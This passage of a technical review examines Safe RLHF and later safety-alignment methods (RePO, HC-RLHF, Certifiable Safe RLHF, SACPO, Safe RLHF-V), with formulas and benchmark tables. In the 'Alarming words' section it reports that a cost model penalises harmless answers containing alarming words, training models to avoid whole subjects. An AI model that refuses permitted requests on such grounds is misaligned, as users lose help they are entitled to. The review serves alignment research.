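Each unsafe response also has a severity level. Minor harm is brief, affects individuals and needs no outside help to put right. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources. About 72.5% of the unsafe responses are moderate, with the rest split almost evenly between the other two levels.

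Ji and colleagues used these labels to train a moderation model to filter harmful exchanges. It separated safe from unsafe exchanges with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 53% for OpenAI's moderation service. The comparison probably overstates the new model's advantage, because it was trained on the group's own definition of harm and the other filters were not. The model was less reliable at grading severity, correctly grading 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones.

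Safe RLHF itself does not use the severity levels. Instructions for a mild prank and a plan for a massacre get the same safety label, and only the rankings can distinguish them. The cost model still matched human judgement fairly well. When people graded the safety of responses, a cost of zero fell between the lowest grade they considered safe and the highest they considered unsafe, as the method requires.

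One experiment in the paper compares three ways of training the three smaller models. The figures are the trained model's win rates against its own starting point, with helpfulness listed first and harmlessness second.

| Starting model | Safe RLHF on *BeaverTails* | Standard RLHF on new data, single preference | Safe RLHF on new data, separate preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (Llama 1) | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
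| Alpaca (Llama 2) | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca (Llama 3) | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Ji and colleagues emphasise that separate preferences beat a single preference, which is true in all six comparisons. But the margins are modest, at three to six points on helpfulness and 0.4 to six on harmlessness. The equivalent gaps in *BeaverTails* were about 20 and 14 points.

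Standard RLHF on the new data also beat Safe RLHF on the old data in all six comparisons. This may be partly because the *BeaverTails* responses came from the original Alpaca-7B, so its reward and cost models were never trained on the newer models' writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the new data also gave better results on the original Alpaca. In this experiment, better data improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than separating the two did.

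## Objections and successors (2024 to 2026)

Other researchers were still building on the group's releases nearly three years after the preprint. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses two of the group's scoring models to fine-tune Pythia-70m, a very small language model. Most methods intended to improve on Safe RLHF also reuse its data, scoring models or test prompts. This makes the methods easier to compare, but a flaw in the Beaver cost model can then distort both training and testing.

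### A limit on the average

Safe RLHF limits average cost, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones, even with the margin d. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5, whose average meets a limit of zero.

Their repair, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts every cost below zero as zero:

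maximise the average of R − λ · max(C, 0)

The two responses now have an average cost of +2.5, and no safe response can bring that below zero. In practice, RePO splits each batch in two. It scores safe responses only on helpfulness and unsafe ones with Safe RLHF's combined score, which weights cost by λ. λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls. A large λ does less damage than in Safe RLHF because it doesn't affect the safe responses.

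Peng and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe, the rule that Dai and colleagues stated and then relaxed. In the proof λ can grow without limit, but the actual algorithm caps it, so the guarantee does not cover a model trained with RePO.

They tested RePO on two base models. The figures are the share of responses that each judge considered safe.

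| Training | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama-3.2-3B, cost model | Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.99% | 23.74% | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO's own authors ran the comparison, and the cost model that judged the responses was the one they had used to train RePO. The GPT-4 columns are better evidence, and RePO's lead is over 20 points in both. (The two judges mostly saw different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't show that the cost model is lenient.)

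In its later rounds, the Peking group required an average cost of −3 or lower. The Safe RLHF versions of Alpaca and Llama in the same experiment would both have met that margin, yet some of their responses had costs above zero. Alpaca's average cost was −12.50, with 9.4% of responses above zero, and Llama's was −6.92, with 23.3% above zero.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) contains a similar case. Safe RLHF and the paper's own method, PbCRL, reached almost the same average cost (−2.97 and −3.03), but their win rates on harmlessness were 76.5% and 82.1%. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with one on the whole distribution of costs. The trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. In the authors' tests, this produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive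 helpfulness.

Even the average is uncertain, because a model can meet the limit on its training prompts and miss it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final exam. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. The finished model answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the true average cost:

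upper bound = sample mean + t · s / √m

Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the confidence required (about 1.3 for 90%). If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns a no-solution message instead of a model.

Suppose the limit is zero and the costs average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 answers, the bound is about −0.3 and the model passes. The same model fails with 100 answers because there is too little evidence, which raises the bound to about +0.8.

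HC-RLHF trains under a stricter limit to improve the odds of passing, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. This term serves the same purpose as the margin d, but the algorithm calculates its size from the spread of the costs and the amount of data.

In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 runs would be 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits on Llama-3.2-3B, once each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. So choosing a larger d doesn't always work, although the Peking group's limit of −3 is well within the range that Safe RLHF met. In GPT-4's comparisons of the two methods on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, and the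 rest were ties.

HC-RLHF's guarantee still covers only average cost, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that give Safe RLHF's costs a meaningful zero. When Dai and colleagues tried this, the resulting model correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe only 55.4% of the time. HC-RLHF can therefore guarantee that average cost stays below a threshold that doesn't separate safe responses from harmful ones. The Safe RLHF baseline in the HC-RLHF tests used the same cost model, so it was weaker than the published method. Anyone using Safe RLHF could add the held-out test and keep the original cost model.

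Moskovitz and colleagues had pointed out that the theoretical guarantees for alternating updates cover only averages over training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this weakness with a modified update that has a convergence proof for the final model.

### Alarming words

All these repairs rely on the cost model. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that it reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model rates the harm of this response at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives 0.70 to a response that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and tells the user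 not to attempt it. Training with such a cost model would teach a language model to avoid certain subjects, even when explaining a refusal.

Pandit and colleagues measured the problem on 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's answers as safe. Their own cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, some harmful and others that only sound dangerous, Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07, compared with 0.89 for the human verdicts.

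These results are hard to reconcile with RePO's evaluation, in which a Beaver cost model accepted 90.58% of a Safe RLHF model's answers. Either the cost model fails badly on the kind of prompt Pandit and colleagues chose, or the two teams applied it differently. The individual examples are persuasive, but the 0.07 figure needs replication.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. Pandit and colleagues argue that because five responses to a prompt produce ten rankings but only five safety labels, the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. But Safe RLHF's published loss adds two label terms to every pair, so there are twenty label terms for ten rankings. If two responses are safe, and the more harmful one has a cost of exactly zero while the other's is lower, the ranking term pushes the first cost up with a gradient of less than 0.5 and the label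 term pushes it down with a gradient of 0.5, so the cost falls. A real network can still misjudge safe responses, but this loss doesn't push their costs above zero.

Certifiable Safe RLHF replaces the rankings with a classifier trained on 2,500 question-answer pairs labelled safe or unsafe. Any response with possible malicious use counts as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Dai and colleagues, however, had found that a plain safety classifier improved harmlessness much less than their full cost model did. The new classifier may do better because its training data deliberately include harmless responses with alarming words.

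The method also replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty:

maximise J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0)

The penalty applies only while the average cost is over the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max / ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. If rewards never exceed 10 and the developer can accept an excess of 0.1, the theorem requires λ to be at least 100. In their experiments, however, they chose a moderate λ by trial rather than from R_max, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. The formula also applies the cut-off at zero to the average, whereas RePO applies it to each response, so the pair with costs of −10 and +5 would get no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint holds only on average.

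Human evaluators compared answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Counting each tie as half a win, Certifiable Safe RLHF won 54% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. In a separate test on 120 jailbreak prompts, Certifiable Safe RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the cost model used to train Certifiable Safe RLHF judged the answers.

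### The cost of PPO

Ordinary PPO uses four large networks: the language model, its reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts rewards. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic. Training with this many networks takes a lot of compute, and PPO is sensitive to its settings.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both reinforcement learning and a separate reward model. It starts from a known result about the standard RLHF objective. For a given reward r, the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

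π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from another's. What remains is a loss that uses only the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(w)/π₀(w) ) − β · log( π(l)/π₀(l) ) )

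Here w is the preferred response and l is the other one. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if w becomes twice as probable and l half as probable. Training with this loss is ordinary supervised learning on the preference pairs.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, extended this to two preferences. If G is a safety score (the reverse of a cost), the best model for a fixed λ is proportional to

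π₀ · exp((R + λG) / β) = [π₀ · exp(R / β)] · exp(λG / β)

The part in square brackets is, up to scaling, the model DPO produces from the helpfulness pairs. The rest has the same form as before, with that model as the new starting point and β/λ in place of β. A developer can therefore run DPO on helpfulness, then run it on harmlessness starting from the resulting model. Wachi and colleagues call this method SACPO. The two steps took about two hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 10 to 20 hours per round for Safe RLHF.

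SACPO has no step that measures how harmful the model's responses are and adjusts λ, so the developer has to choose λ by hand, the task Safe RLHF was meant to remove. Choosing by hand is much faster with SACPO, though, since trying four values takes about five hours in all. A variant called P-SACPO reduces the work further. It trains one deliberately over-cautious model and averages its weights with those of the helpful model, so changing the balance between helpfulness and safety needs no further training.

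Wachi and colleagues ran their comparison on Alpaca-7B with GPT-4 as the judge. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 red-teaming prompts, because using red-teaming prompts for both in early trials had overstated the helpfulness of safe models such as Beaver-v2. The figures are win rates against Alpaca-7B.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
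| DPO, helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO (β/λ = 0.025) | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| P-SACPO (75% cautious model) | 76.4% | 76.8% |

Beaver-v1 is a fair baseline because it was trained on the same data. A model trained with DPO on the harmlessness pairs alone also clearly beat Beaver-v1 on harmlessness and matched it on helpfulness, which suggests that much of SACPO's advantage comes from using DPO instead of PPO. In theory, the order of SACPO's two steps doesn't matter, but in one setting, starting with harmlessness cut the helpfulness win rate to 42.8%.

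In RePO's tests, SACPO's safety advantage over Safe RLHF didn't carry over to a newer base model. With Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 rated 59.50% of SACPO's answers safe, compared with 51.16% of Safe RLHF's. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 24.95% and 45.91%, and SACPO's average cost was above zero.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces C-DPO, which keeps the reward and cost models but uses them to relabel existing preference pairs by R − λC. It then runs DPO on the new labels and adjusts λ. C-DPO had a higher average reward than Beaver-v1 (4.26 against 0.39), but its average cost was less safe (−0.58 against −11.64, where lower is safer). It also started from Llama-2-7B, a newer model than the Alpaca model used for Beaver-v1. SafeDPO (2025) builds the safety constraint into a single round of supervised learning.

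*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged. LARA uses a small set of prompts to find the right λ, then samples several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest R − λC. In the paper's own tests on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best, ahead of both LARA and SafeDPO. This result held with both the Peking group's released scoring models and GPT-4o-mini.

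That paper also gives a reason for caution about GPT judges. Across all the methods tested, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for ratings from the Peking group's models. A judge that partly merges the two qualities is poorly suited to testing methods designed to separate them, and most of the rival methods' claims depend on GPT-4's ratings.

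### Video and images

In 2024 the Peking group extended its two-part judgements to generated video with a dataset called SafeSora. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) then applied the whole method to models that answer questions about images. The group first built a new dataset, BeaverTails-V, because the pictures in existing ones barely mattered. Removing the images from SPA-VL, an earlier dataset, reduced the share of harmful answers from the model Qwen2-VL-7B only from 10.8% to 4.0%, while removing them from BeaverTails-V reduced it from 27.6% to 3.6%.

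Ji and colleagues collected images by searching for keywords in 20 categories of harm, and a language model wrote eight prompts for each image. Several models answered the resulting 32,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired a randomly chosen answer with the one least like it. The pairs have separate rankings for helpfulness and safety, and a seven-point safety scale runs from −3 for severe harm to +3 for a refusal that explains the danger and gives advice. The researchers cite evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators to justify the labelling, so the "human feedback" in the paper's full title may have come partly from a machine.

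Ordinary updates to λ could make these models collapse, so Safe RLHF-V caps λ. Ji and colleagues describe a training run in which λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while harmful answers became rarer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. They also compared fixed and adaptive weights on Qwen2-VL-7B. Results with a fixed weight depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. An adaptive weight kept both win rates near 70% wherever λ started. This is better evidence for adjusting λ than the original paper had, although it comes from the same group.

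GPT-4o judged the trained models against their starting points on BeaverTails-V:

| Starting model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.9% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF-V improved both helpfulness and safety for all three models on five test sets. Its safety gains were modest for a method designed to improve safety. When trained only on the safety rankings, DPO won 79.3% of safety comparisons on LLaVA-1.5-7B and PPO won 95.7%. The cost model also needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, while the cost model ranked only 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. With 15,000 pairs, the cost model reached 79.3%.
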